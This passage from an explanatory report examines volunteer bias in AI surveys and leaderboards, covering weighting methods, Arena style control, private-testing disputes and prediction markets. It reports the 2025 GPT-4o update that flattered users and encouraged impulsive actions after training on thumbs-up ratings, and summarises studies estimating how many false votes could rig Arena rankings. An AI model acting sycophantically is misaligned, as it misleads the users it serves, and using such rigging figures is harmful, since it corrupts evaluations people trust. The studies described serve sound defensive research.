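A better way to learn about the silent 400 is to pick some of them at random and try much harder to reach them, with a phone call, more money or a shorter questionnaire. Suppose the company picks 50, gets answers from 45, and 18 of those (40%) are favourable. The estimate for everyone invited is then 0.6 × 63% + 0.4 × 40%, or 54%. This time the figure for the silent group is measured, although having only 45 answers adds about 6 points of uncertainty to the total. If only ten of the 50 had answered, the company would have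 heard from the most cooperative refusers and learned little about the rest. Even a few conversations can show whether the original result is too high or too low, as METR's did. A survey that recruits through posts on X can't do any of this, because nobody has a list of the people who saw the post and ignored it.

When a survey runs repeatedly, its average can change because people changed their minds or because different people answered. Suppose half of a panel of 100 people rate AI's future importance at 7 and the other half at 8.5, so the average is 7.75. If 20 of the people who answered 7 lose interest and leave, the average rises to 7.94, although nobody has changed their mind.

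The rise of 0.2 points that LEAP reported for its experts over nine months is about the same size. Dropout can't explain it, because the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the change only from the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, although the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first round and the second. The share of these experts who thought AI would most likely rank with technologies of the century, such as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. Many individual ratings changed by much more than the average, with 15% of all participants raising theirs by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

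Following only the people who stay for all nine months can still give a misleading trend, because they may have reacted to the news differently from those who left. The organiser can partly check for this by comparing the two groups' first answers. If those were similar, the departures probably matter less. When publishing the trend, the organiser should state how many people it follows and how many dropped out.

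### Weighting, and why it can fail

Post-stratification is the simplest correction. The organiser divides respondents into groups whose shares of the population are known, averages the answers within each group, and weights each average by the group's share. The method assumes that, within each group, the people who answered gave the same answers on average as those who didn't would have given.

To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose 30% of a company's users are AI enthusiasts. Of the enthusiasts, 90% approve of its chatbot, compared with 40% of other users. The true approval rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 55%. If enthusiasts are five times as likely to answer a survey, they make up 68% of the respondents. The table shows what the company would report, assuming half of its users are under 40.

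| Weighting | Reported approval |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| By age, if enthusiasm is equally common at every age | 74% |
| By age, if 50% of the under-40s and 10% of the others are enthusiasts | 70% |
| By enthusiasm, with its true share of 30% | 55% |
| By enthusiasm, with a wrong guess of 40% | 60% |

Weighting by age has no effect in the second row, because every age group contains the same excess of enthusiasts. In the third row, age and enthusiasm are closely linked, but weighting by age still removes only about 4 of the 19 points of error, because enthusiasts within each age group are still five times as likely to answer as other users. The company gets the right result only by weighting on enthusiasm itself, which requires knowing how common enthusiasm is among all users.

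It could look for a substitute in its own records, such as the number of days each person used the chatbot last month. Someone surveying a whole country could ask respondents how often they use AI and take the national figures from a good probability survey. Either would probably help more than another demographic variable. But a heavy user isn't always an enthusiast. Some people use a chatbot all day because their employer requires it.

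Weighting also makes the result less precise. In the fourth row, each enthusiast has a weight of 0.44 and each other respondent has a weight of 2.2, so 1,000 respondents are only about as informative as 600 with equal weights. That loss of precision is well worth accepting to remove an error of 19 points, but not if the weights are unrelated to the answers.

### Raking and multilevel regression

Post-stratification on many variables leaves too few people in each combination of categories. LEAP's researchers weighted their public group of 1,400 people by six variables. With two genders, three party groups and four categories for each of the other four variables, there would be 1,536 combinations, and many would be empty.

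Raking avoids this by matching one variable at a time. Suppose a sample has 40 young graduates, 20 young non-graduates, 20 older graduates and 20 older non-graduates, while the population is half young and 40% graduates. The organiser first weights the young down and the older people up until each group counts as 50. Graduates then count as 58, but should count as 40, so the organiser weights them down and non-graduates up. That leaves the young at 47, so the organiser adjusts age again, and continues until both age and education match the population.

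LEAP uses this method, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes as standard in opinion polling. It needs only the population totals for each variable, so the organiser doesn't have to know how many young graduates there are. But raking won't fully correct for a combination of traits, such as being a young graduate, that makes people more likely to respond than youth and a degree would each predict. It also relies on respondents and non-respondents with the same traits holding similar views, so raking the imaginary company's survey by age and education could leave the result at 74%.

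Multilevel regression with post-stratification is another way to handle groups with few respondents. The analyst fits a statistical model that predicts people's answers from their traits. For a group with only three respondents, the model relies partly on answers from similar groups, but for a group with 300, it relies almost entirely on that group's own answers. The analyst then predicts an answer for every combination of traits in the population and averages the predictions, weighting each by that combination's share of the population.

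The method can correct a very skewed sample if the analyst has the right variables. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang et al., 2015) applied it to polls of Xbox users, 93% of them men, during the 2012 American presidential campaign. The corrected estimates were in line with those of leading poll analysts. But the polls had recorded each person's party and previous vote, which are very strong predictors of the next vote. No predictor of opinions about AI is measured so well. The results also depend on the model, and a model fitted mostly to enthusiasts' answers will predict similar answers for everyone else.

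### Response-propensity weights

An organiser can estimate how likely each kind of person was to respond and weight responses by the inverse of that chance, instead of matching population totals. If 50% of former participants reply to an invitation and 10% of newcomers do, each former participant who replies stands for two people and each newcomer for ten. This works well when the organiser has a list of everyone invited and knows something relevant about them. For an open survey with no such list, the organiser can estimate the chances by comparing the volunteers with a probability sample that answered the same background questions.

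Using these weights means assuming that the recorded traits explain the link between responding and the answer, and that everyone had some chance of responding. The second assumption fails for METR's developers who refuse any study that takes away their AI tools. No weight can correct for their absence, because the sample has nobody like them to count more heavily. People with a tiny chance of responding cause a milder version of the problem. If the estimated chance is 1%, one respondent counts as 100 people, and a careless answer from that person can move the result noticeably. Organisers often cap such weights, which makes the result steadier but leaves some of the distortion.

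### Bounds

Bounds give a range instead of a single estimate, and they can be calculated without assumptions about the people who didn't answer. In the example with 1,000 invitations, 380 of the 600 people who replied were favourable. If none of the other 400 are favourable, the true share is 38%, and if all of them are, it is 78%. The true share must be in that range if people answered honestly. With 10,000 volunteers out of a million users, the same calculation gives a range 99 percentage points wide.

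A modest assumption makes the range more useful. Suppose the company assumes that people who approve of its chatbot are at least as likely to respond as people who don't, but no more than three times as likely. Its survey found 74% approval, or odds of about 2.85 to 1. Dividing by three gives 0.95 to 1, or 49%, so the true share is between 49% and 74%, a range that includes the correct figure of 55%. Raising the limit from three to five lowers the bottom of the range to 36%.

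Past surveys can help to choose the limit. Meng suggests collecting values of ρ from earlier cases where the true answer became known, and using them to judge the likely error in the next survey. He collected such values for each American state after the 2016 election. An organiser who has twice compared volunteers with a probability sample could do something similar, although two comparisons would be a weak basis for a firm limit.

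### Random invitation

Surveyors can choose people at random instead of correcting a volunteer sample, but this works only if most of those chosen respond. The Census Bureau picked households at random for its vaccination survey, but more than nine in ten didn't answer, and the result was still 14 points too high. Likewise, the imaginary company would still get 74% from its survey if it invited people at random but enthusiasts remained five times as likely to reply.

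Random invitation gives the company a list of people it can pay, remind and call. If these efforts get replies from 90% of enthusiasts and 60% of the others, the survey result will be 60% before any weighting, only 5 points too high. A few hundred people reached this way are more useful than 10,000 who found the questionnaire themselves. The company would also know who didn't answer, which makes every check and correction easier.

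The organiser of a forecasting crowd first has to decide what the forecast is for. LEAP's weights make sense for learning what Americans expect, but they don't necessarily make the forecast more accurate, since the whole population may know less than the people who volunteered. If AI Digest wanted its median to predict benchmark scores, it would gain little by giving more weight to people with later timelines, because they were about as accurate as people with earlier ones. If it wanted to report when AI researchers expect human-level machines, the 421 people who answered would be the wrong sample, however well they had forecast the year.

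## Volunteer ratings of chatbots, on leaderboards and in products

Anyone can visit Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, which encourages visitors in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like. It has no list of people to invite, remind or pay. Before a vote changes a rating, the visitor, Arena and the AI companies have all made choices that affect what the rating means.

### From visitor to rating

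By June 2026 Arena had more than 10 million visitors a month and had collected 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. The *FAQ* describes the visitors as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give the share of each. Arena doesn't appear to publish its voters' ages, jobs or countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), by contrast, estimates trends in ChatGPT use by country, age and the gender that users' names suggest. Without a similar profile, outsiders can't weight Arena's votes to match another population, and Meng's formula implies that an estimate from even 82 million votes could be far off.

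Some visitors also have more influence than others because they vote more often. In its first three months, in 2023, Arena collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses, an average of 2.8 votes per address. Even with an average that low, a small group can cast most of the votes. For example, if 900 people vote once each and 100 people vote 20 times each, the most active tenth cast 69% of the votes.

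More is known about what visitors ask. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers April to July 2025, when about 26% of conversations involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Slightly more than half were in English. The mix of requests affects the results when models have different strengths. Suppose one model beats another in 70% of votes on coding and 50% of votes on everything else. It would win 55% of votes on Arena, but only 51% in a company where 5% of requests are about code. Arena publishes separate tables for some kinds of request, so a reader can correct for what people ask much more easily than for who they are. The measured shares also depend on the AI model that sorts the requests. When Arena replaced that model, the share classed as "instruction following" dropped substantially, mostly because the new model applied the label more strictly.

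Voting on Arena is optional, but the site reveals the models' names only after a vote, so a curious visitor has a reason to vote even without a preference. Visitors can then continue the conversation with two new models, which both receive the winning reply as context. About 70% of votes in the 2025 data were the first in their conversation. Google's Gemini models did worse in later rounds and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, so a model's rating depends partly on how many visitors continue after the first vote.

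In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary conversations with a single chatbot into comparisons, and it has counted those votes since May. It ignores people who skip the vote, so it counts only people who were willing to pick a winner. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the reply on the left had an advantage in these comparisons, as did models from the company whose chatbot had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings in its text, image, search and document tables.

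Companies decide which models to enter, and Arena decides how often each one appears. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require every comparison to include at least one publicly available model. Only 20% of comparisons have to be between two such models, so up to 80% could involve an unreleased model. Arena shows new and leading models more often, partly to give visitors better replies, and reweights the votes to compensate.

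Arena then limits the number of votes it keeps on the most frequently repeated requests, which removes about 10% of the total. It also drops another group of votes, under 4%, from conversations in which people tried to identify the models. The remaining votes go into the Bradley–Terry model.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters can reward a reply for how it looks. Surge AI, which sells expert ratings, claims that voters skim replies and pick whatever is long and heavily formatted. Arena's own analysis supports a milder version of this claim. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (August 2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control", which estimates how much a reply's length and formatting affect its chance of winning.

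In an invented example of style control, models A and B are compared 200 times. In 100 comparisons, A's reply is twice as long as B's, and A wins 64. In the other 100, the replies are equally long, and A wins 50. Without style control, A's 57% share of the votes gives it a 49-point lead. With style control, A and B have the same rating, and the extra length accounts for a 100-point advantage in the comparisons where A's reply was longer.

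The regression does this for all models at once. It adds a term for length to the difference between the two models' ratings:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and γ (gamma) is the effect of length, estimated together with the models' strengths. Dividing by the total length makes the same difference count for more between short replies. A reply of 520 tokens (word fragments) against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

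After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. On hard requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than any kind of formatting.

Tone also affects ratings. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to sort replies by tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and positive ones did so 59% of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, possibly because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them. These gaps may arise partly because better models happen to be more cheerful. In a regression that controlled for model strength and formatting, a positive tone still helped, but the coefficient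 for length was more than five times as large as any other.

A friendly tone is different from agreeing with the user, since a cheerful reply can still correct a mistake. Neither set of style features measures agreement, so a model keeps any votes it gains by telling voters they are right.

Style control can also overcorrect. Suppose that, in the example of A and B, A's longer replies won because they showed the steps of a calculation and were more often correct. The regression would still attribute those wins to length and take away points that A deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest randomised trials, in which researchers could vary a reply's length without changing its content. Arena switched its search table back to plain ratings in August 2025 after finding that style had different effects in search. Style control also uses the same votes as the plain ratings,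 so it does not correct for who visits the site.

A more direct remedy is to check whether the replies are true. In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking based on factual accuracy as well as votes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 unnamed models on Arena before the release. The paper's conference abstract adds that the one Meta made public reached second place. That model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, wasn't the version that people could download.

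Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, promised to test the downloadable version and said it would tighten its rules. TechCrunch reported on 11 April that the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

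The voters may have honestly preferred the experimental version, but readers of the table took its rating to describe a different model. Style was probably part of its appeal, because Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version ranked lower once they controlled for formatting and tone. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, since the two versions may have differed in other ways.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

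When a company tests several versions and publishes only the best score, luck tends to inflate that score. Suppose every score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single test is right on average. If the company tests two identical copies, at least one score will be too high in three cases out of four, so the better score is 5 points too high on average. With three copies, the best score is 7.5 points too high on average.

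Real errors vary in size. The earlier formula for Arena's margins of error implies a typical error of about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000. If all the copies are identical and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score will be too high by these amounts on average:

| Identical copies tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
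| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That's correct, since two such scores would typically differ by about 12 points. But a company benefits from that noise if it can publish the 1069 and withhold the 1052.

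The versions a company tests usually aren't identical, so the best score reflects a real difference as well as luck. Suppose 20 versions have true ratings that vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The highest-scoring version will score about 39 points above the average version. About 36 of those points are real, and fewer than 4 are luck. Collecting more votes will remove only the part due to luck.

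### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Google had 10 unnamed models on the main site between January and March 2025, in addition to Meta's 27, and that no academic laboratory had any. Google and OpenAI each had a model in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the start-up Reka never had one in more than 3.3%.

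Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which builds competing models, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies. Arena answered the paper point by point.

| Issue | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from private tests | About 50 or 100 points in a simulation | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, then falling to zero |
| Who may test privately | A few preferred companies, under an unstated policy | Any company, if there is capacity, under rules public since March 2024 |
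| Open models' share | Fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% if models such as Llama and Gemma count |
| Training on Arena's data | More than doubled a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it can't show a gain in human votes |
| Unequal appearances | Favour large companies | The best models appear more often because users like them |

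Some of these points hardly conflict. Singh and colleagues separately counted models that anyone can download but that aren't fully open source, which received 29.7% of the data. Adding the 8.9% gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The dispute over the gain from private tests is mainly about assumptions. Arena simulated identical submissions, so the 11-point gain it found is all luck. That gain is close to the 14 points in the table above, and it shrinks as new votes arrive. If Arena keeps the 3,000 old votes in the calculation, 2,000 new ones would reduce the gain to about 7 points, and 27,000 would reduce it to about 1.

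Singh and colleagues simulated versions that differed in quality, so their figure reflects both quality and luck. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much variation they chose to assume. This seems right. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The first gain would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, and the paper doesn't show that either matches the versions that companies test. Arena also says that the simulation left out the Bradley–Terry model. The paper describes simulating votes and fitting that model to them, so this objection may apply to an earlier draft.

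Arena also argues that a real gain is good, because a useful test should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, provided that the company releases the version it tested and that the person's tastes resemble those of Arena's voters. It is less convincing for someone comparing companies, because a company that picks the best of 27 versions will probably rank higher than an equally skilled rival that enters only one. Choosing by votes also favours whatever appeals to Arena's visitors, including style, and fresh votes from the same sort of people won't correct that.

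Because of the reweighting, frequent appearances don't directly raise a model's rating, but they do give its company more of the visitors' requests. When Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. They note that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a strong correlation across ordinary models doesn't prove that a model trained for one would improve equally on the other.

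Arena changed some of its rules after the dispute. In September 2025 it began marking scores from pre-release tests as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes had arrived. Arena had promised in its reply to set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, but the rules dated 30 April 2026 require only "enough". A company that wants to rank a model just before releasing it must now confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

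Arena's rules of April 2026 still allow a company to test several versions privately and withdraw any of them. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a fixed number of private versions, perhaps three at a time, but the rules require neither. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model was the company's only attempt or the best of fifty. With tens of thousands of fresh votes, luck no longer affects the model's score much, but the number of attempts still matters for judging how well the company's other models would do.

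### Thumbs-up buttons

Chatbot companies collect ratings inside their own products too, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Users select themselves twice, first by choosing the product and then by deciding which replies to rate. In its published accounts of its user feedback, OpenAI doesn't say what share of ChatGPT users click the buttons or how those users differ from the rest.

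The second choice alone can badly distort the result. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 800 satisfy the user and 200 don't. If users click thumbs-up on 2% of the good replies and thumbs-down on 10% of the bad ones, the company gets 16 positive ratings and 20 negative ones. Measured approval is 44%, although 80% of replies were satisfactory. If a new version is no better but praises its users, and satisfied users become twice as likely to click, positive ratings double to 32 and measured approval rises to 62%.

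An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how this kind of feedback can mislead a developer. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of reply more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change may have contributed, so the episode doesn't show how much flattery the ratings alone caused.

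Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the standard evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

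The trial probably avoided some of the self-selection that affects the feedback buttons, because OpenAI also looked at how much people used each version and which of two replies they preferred. But none of these measures distinguishes a reply that pleases someone from one that helps them. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, though some may enjoy it for months.

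OpenAI also said it would evaluate models for flattery before releasing them and might let interested users try new versions early. Those testers might spot faults, but because they would also be volunteers, their approval would be weak evidence of what users in general think.

### Complaints that a model got worse

*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how users complained after the GPT-4o update that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI confirmed this within days. Ratings and trial results from one self-selected group had suggested that people liked the new version, while complaints from another suggested that something was wrong with it. Both could be accurate, since people who enjoy praise have little reason to complain about it. The complaints were more useful in this case because they described a specific behaviour that OpenAI could check.

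A count of complaints is much weaker evidence. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and hasn't changed, but each week one user in 100,000 complains online that it has got worse. That makes 1,000 complaints a week, enough to fill a forum. People who have noticed no change rarely post about it. If the number suddenly rises to 5,000, something may have gone wrong, but a single popular post could also have encouraged thousands of people to look for faults.

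Complaints can also grow because users become harder to please, as Arena's voters did. Some users may therefore believe that an unchanged chatbot has declined. But developers can make a model worse without announcing it, so a chatbot may have declined even if the company says it released no update.

The best test is to give the old and new versions the same requests and have people compare the replies without knowing which version wrote each. Outsiders usually lose access to the old version, but they can save its replies to a fixed set of requests and repeat the requests later. They should choose the requests before any complaints appear, because requests taken from complaints are ones on which the chatbot recently did badly. Chatbots often give different replies to the same request, so some of those requests would probably have gotten better replies earlier even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

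## Dishonest answers, rigged votes and fake respondents

Volunteers can distort a pooled result even when they all answer honestly. Some people also have a reason to mislead. Contestants want a prize, traders want to win a bet, AI companies and their fans want a better rank, and paid respondents want their fee for as little work as possible.

### Contestants who exaggerate

A single prize for the best score encourages exaggeration, as in the ten-question contest described earlier, and can do so even with two contestants and one question. Suppose two contestants forecast whether a model will pass a test by December, and both think the chance is 70%. The lower Brier score wins the whole prize, and a tie splits it. If both say 70%, each can expect half the prize. But if one says 71%, that person has a 70% chance of winning everything, because they win if the model passes. The other would then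 do better to say 72%, and so on until both say 100%. At that point neither gains by giving a lower answer, because it would win only if the model fails.

In a larger field, some contestants do best at the opposite extreme. If ten people all say 100%, each can expect a tenth of the prize, while anyone who switches to 0% has a 30% chance of winning it all. Once seven people say 100% and three say 0%, each can again expect a tenth, and nobody has a reason to switch. The mean of those answers is still 70%, but the median, which normally protects a lay panel from extreme answers, would be badly wrong at 100%. Real contestants won't divide so neatly. A cheat with two accounts could avoid these calculations by entering 100% on one and 0% on the other, which would guarantee at least a share of first place.

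The simplest remedy is to pay everyone according to their own Brier score, which rewards honesty whatever the others say, but the total payout then grows with the number of contestants. Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, proposed paying each person the difference between their own score and the average of the others' scores. Nobody can change the others' scores, so honesty still earns the most on average. The total payout also stays fixed. Some of the payments are negative, so the organiser has to add a flat fee large enough to cover the largest possible loss.

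Jens Witkowski and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, kept the single prize but awarded it by lottery. With two contestants and one question, each starts with a 50% chance of winning. Half the difference between their Brier scores is then added to the better forecaster's chance and subtracted from the other's. If both say 70%, each keeps a 50% chance. A contestant who says 100% instead has a 54.5% chance if the model passes and a 24.5% chance if it fails. If the true probability of passing is 70%, that averages 45.5%, so exaggerating lowers the contestant's chance of winning.

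With several questions, each has its own lottery for a single point, and the person with the most points wins. Witkowski and colleagues proved that honest forecasts give a contestant the best chance of winning if the events are independent. Questions about AI progress often aren't, since one strong new model can raise the best score on several benchmarks in the same week, so the guarantee may not hold exactly. The best forecaster can also lose through bad luck in the lotteries, which contestants may resent.

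### Traders who want to move a price

Someone might buy contracts in a prediction market just to make an event look more likely, perhaps because journalists quote the price. Other traders can profit by selling to the manipulator at the inflated price. How long the distortion lasts depends on how soon they notice.

In the older experiments, attempts to manipulate betting markets had little lasting effect. Colin Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 or $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them shortly before the race. On average, they had almost no effect on how other people bet. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, made large random trades in a small real-money market on the 2000 American presidential election. Prices moved, then quickly returned to near their earlier levels. Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David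 Porter (2006) paid some traders in a laboratory market to push the price up. The other traders allowed for this, and the price stayed about as accurate as before.

In a larger, more recent and less reassuring experiment, reported in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, the play-money site. The effects on prices faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to move if they had more traders, more trading and an outside source of probabilities, such as a published forecast. None of these experiments focused on AI, but a market on an obscure AI milestone, with a dozen traders and no outside forecast, is the kind that Rasooly and Rozzi found easiest to move.

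Reported trading volume can make a market look safer than it is. In October 2024, Polymarket, a large prediction-market site, reported $2.7 billion in bets on the American presidential election. Two research firms, Chaos Labs and Inca Digital, found signs of widespread wash trading on the site (Fortune, 2024). Wash traders buy and sell the same shares, often in effect with themselves, which raises the volume without putting money at risk. Such trades don't add anyone who would correct a false price.

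A manipulator can also feed false information to other traders. In August 2026 a made-up company called Median Strategies released fake election polls, which several news organisations reported as genuine. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that people immediately suspected an attempt to move the betting markets. The 21-year-old behind the polls called them a social experiment and said he had placed no bets on those races. Kalshi, another large site, found no such bets in his account, according to two people with knowledge of his trades. Polymarket was still checking its overseas site, where people can trade anonymously. A forged benchmark result could mislead traders in an AI market in the same way.

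### Bets on Arena's ranking

Some markets pay out according to which company leads Arena's table, which gives people a reason to manipulate the votes. A trader who manipulates only the market price has to sell before it falls back.

The sums bet on AI models are no longer trivial. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* put trading in AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025. After the release of GPT-5, one trader made $10,000 in a few hours by noticing that others had misread a ranking site. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, one group of contracts on Arena's ranking of 30 June 2026 had reached $5 million in volume from 7,380 traders by late May. By 11 June, Polymarket Explorer showed $1.79 million in volume for the contract on whether Anthropic would have the best model, which was priced at 86 cents.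 Other markets are much smaller. For a contract for 20 June, Polymarket Explorer listed only about $4,000 of trading on the favourite.

The June market uses the ratings without style control, as they stand at noon Eastern time on 30 June. If two models share a rank, the one with the higher score wins, even if the scores differ only in decimals that the table doesn't display. A lead far inside the margin of error therefore pays as much as a lead of 100 points. Someone who spent $5,000 on the second-placed company at 10 cents a contract would collect $50,000 if a slight shift in the votes put it first. In practice, the purchase would push up the price, especially in a thin market, and reduce the profit.

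Nobody appears to have documented anyone rigging Arena votes to win such a bet. In January 2025 Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard, but that was before the trading described above. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that there has been no rigging, because a careful rigger looks much like a voter with strong preferences, and outsiders can't match Arena's voters to Polymarket's traders.

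People have bet on outcomes they controlled. Boise State Public Radio reports that a former congressman bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address. An employee of an AI company who knew the date of its next release could also profit from an Arena market without manipulating any votes.

### What it costs to rig a ranking

Two research teams estimated in 2025 how many false votes it would take to change Arena's ranking. Both worked offline, adding simulated votes to about 1.7 million real past votes, and both told Arena about the weakness before publishing.

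In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated that rigging a leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes. Min and colleagues claimed that hundreds were enough to improve a model's rank. The two figures are not directly comparable because the teams defined votes differently. Huang, Nasr and colleagues counted a vote only if the rigger cast it believing that the favoured model was one of the two on the screen. They counted every request as an interaction, whether or not the rigger voted. Min and colleagues called all of these interactions votes.

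Moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes on comparisons that included it, but 45,000 interactions in total. The difference is large because, if two of 129 models are drawn at random, any one of them appears in only about one comparison in 65.

| Move simulated by Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
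| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Min and colleagues report that the first team's method needed at least 10,000 votes to gain a single place, while their own needed hundreds. However, the models in their main simulations started at about 92nd on average, where rivals are close together and places are easier to gain. These models rose by about ten places with 20,000 false votes and perfect knowledge of which models were on the screen. The simulations therefore don't show that a few hundred votes could put a model first.

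Real voters would dilute the false votes only slightly. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes to the simulation, the models boosted by false votes lost about one of the places they had gained.

Neither team could test Arena as it is today. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes and found that raising a model two or three places took false votes equal to less than 2% of the total. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes in the table. Arena's main text table now has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain might take up to 100,000 false ones. Its code and search tables are closer in size to the study's set, and a couple of thousand might be enough there. The researchers did not try this on a live ranking.

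False wins also raise a model's rating more when it has few votes. Arena's rules allow it to list a model after 1,000 votes. If a new model has won half of 1,000 votes against rivals with settled ratings, 50 false wins raise its rating by about 17 points. After 20,000 votes, the same 50 add less than one point. Each false vote therefore has the most effect in the days after a release, when a company most wants a good result and reporters are most likely to write about it.

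Rankings can be manipulated without false votes. Fleisig and colleagues simulated two ways of doing this. In the first, people made only the kinds of requests that suit one model and then voted honestly, so checking individual votes would not expose them. In the second, companies entered extra models to weaken a rival's position. Either method raised some models by up to 15 places, and the two together by up to 45.

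Arena had some protection before these studies, including limits on voting speed, checks for suspicious users and a service that blocks automated visitors. Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software. Arena's own researchers worked on that paper, which gave them the data to design defences, but nobody independent has published a test of how well the new ones work.

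### When two honest votes decide first place

Close rankings are fragile even when nobody cheats. In the removal experiment described earlier, Huang, Shen and colleagues (a different team from Huang and Nasr's) changed Arena's top model by dropping two votes. Both votes were unexpected losses by the second-place model, to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without them it came first.

| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of the total |
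|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| American professional basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena, search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball figure shows that the top of a ranking can be fragile when competitors are nearly equal, even though nobody thinks of the league's results as rigged or careless. The ranking from MT-bench, the smaller test with expert judges, was much less fragile, but it compared only six models, which makes clear gaps between them more likely. Huang, Shen and colleagues found no consistent difference between rankings from human and AI judges.

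These figures mean that rigging is easiest when two models are almost tied, which is another reason for readers to treat such models as tied, as Arena's own ranks do. A prediction market can't treat them as tied because it has to pay somebody.

### Respondents who aren't what they claim to be

Paid respondents rarely care about a survey's results. They want the fee, and the quickest way to earn it may be to invent a profile, click at random or let an AI system answer.

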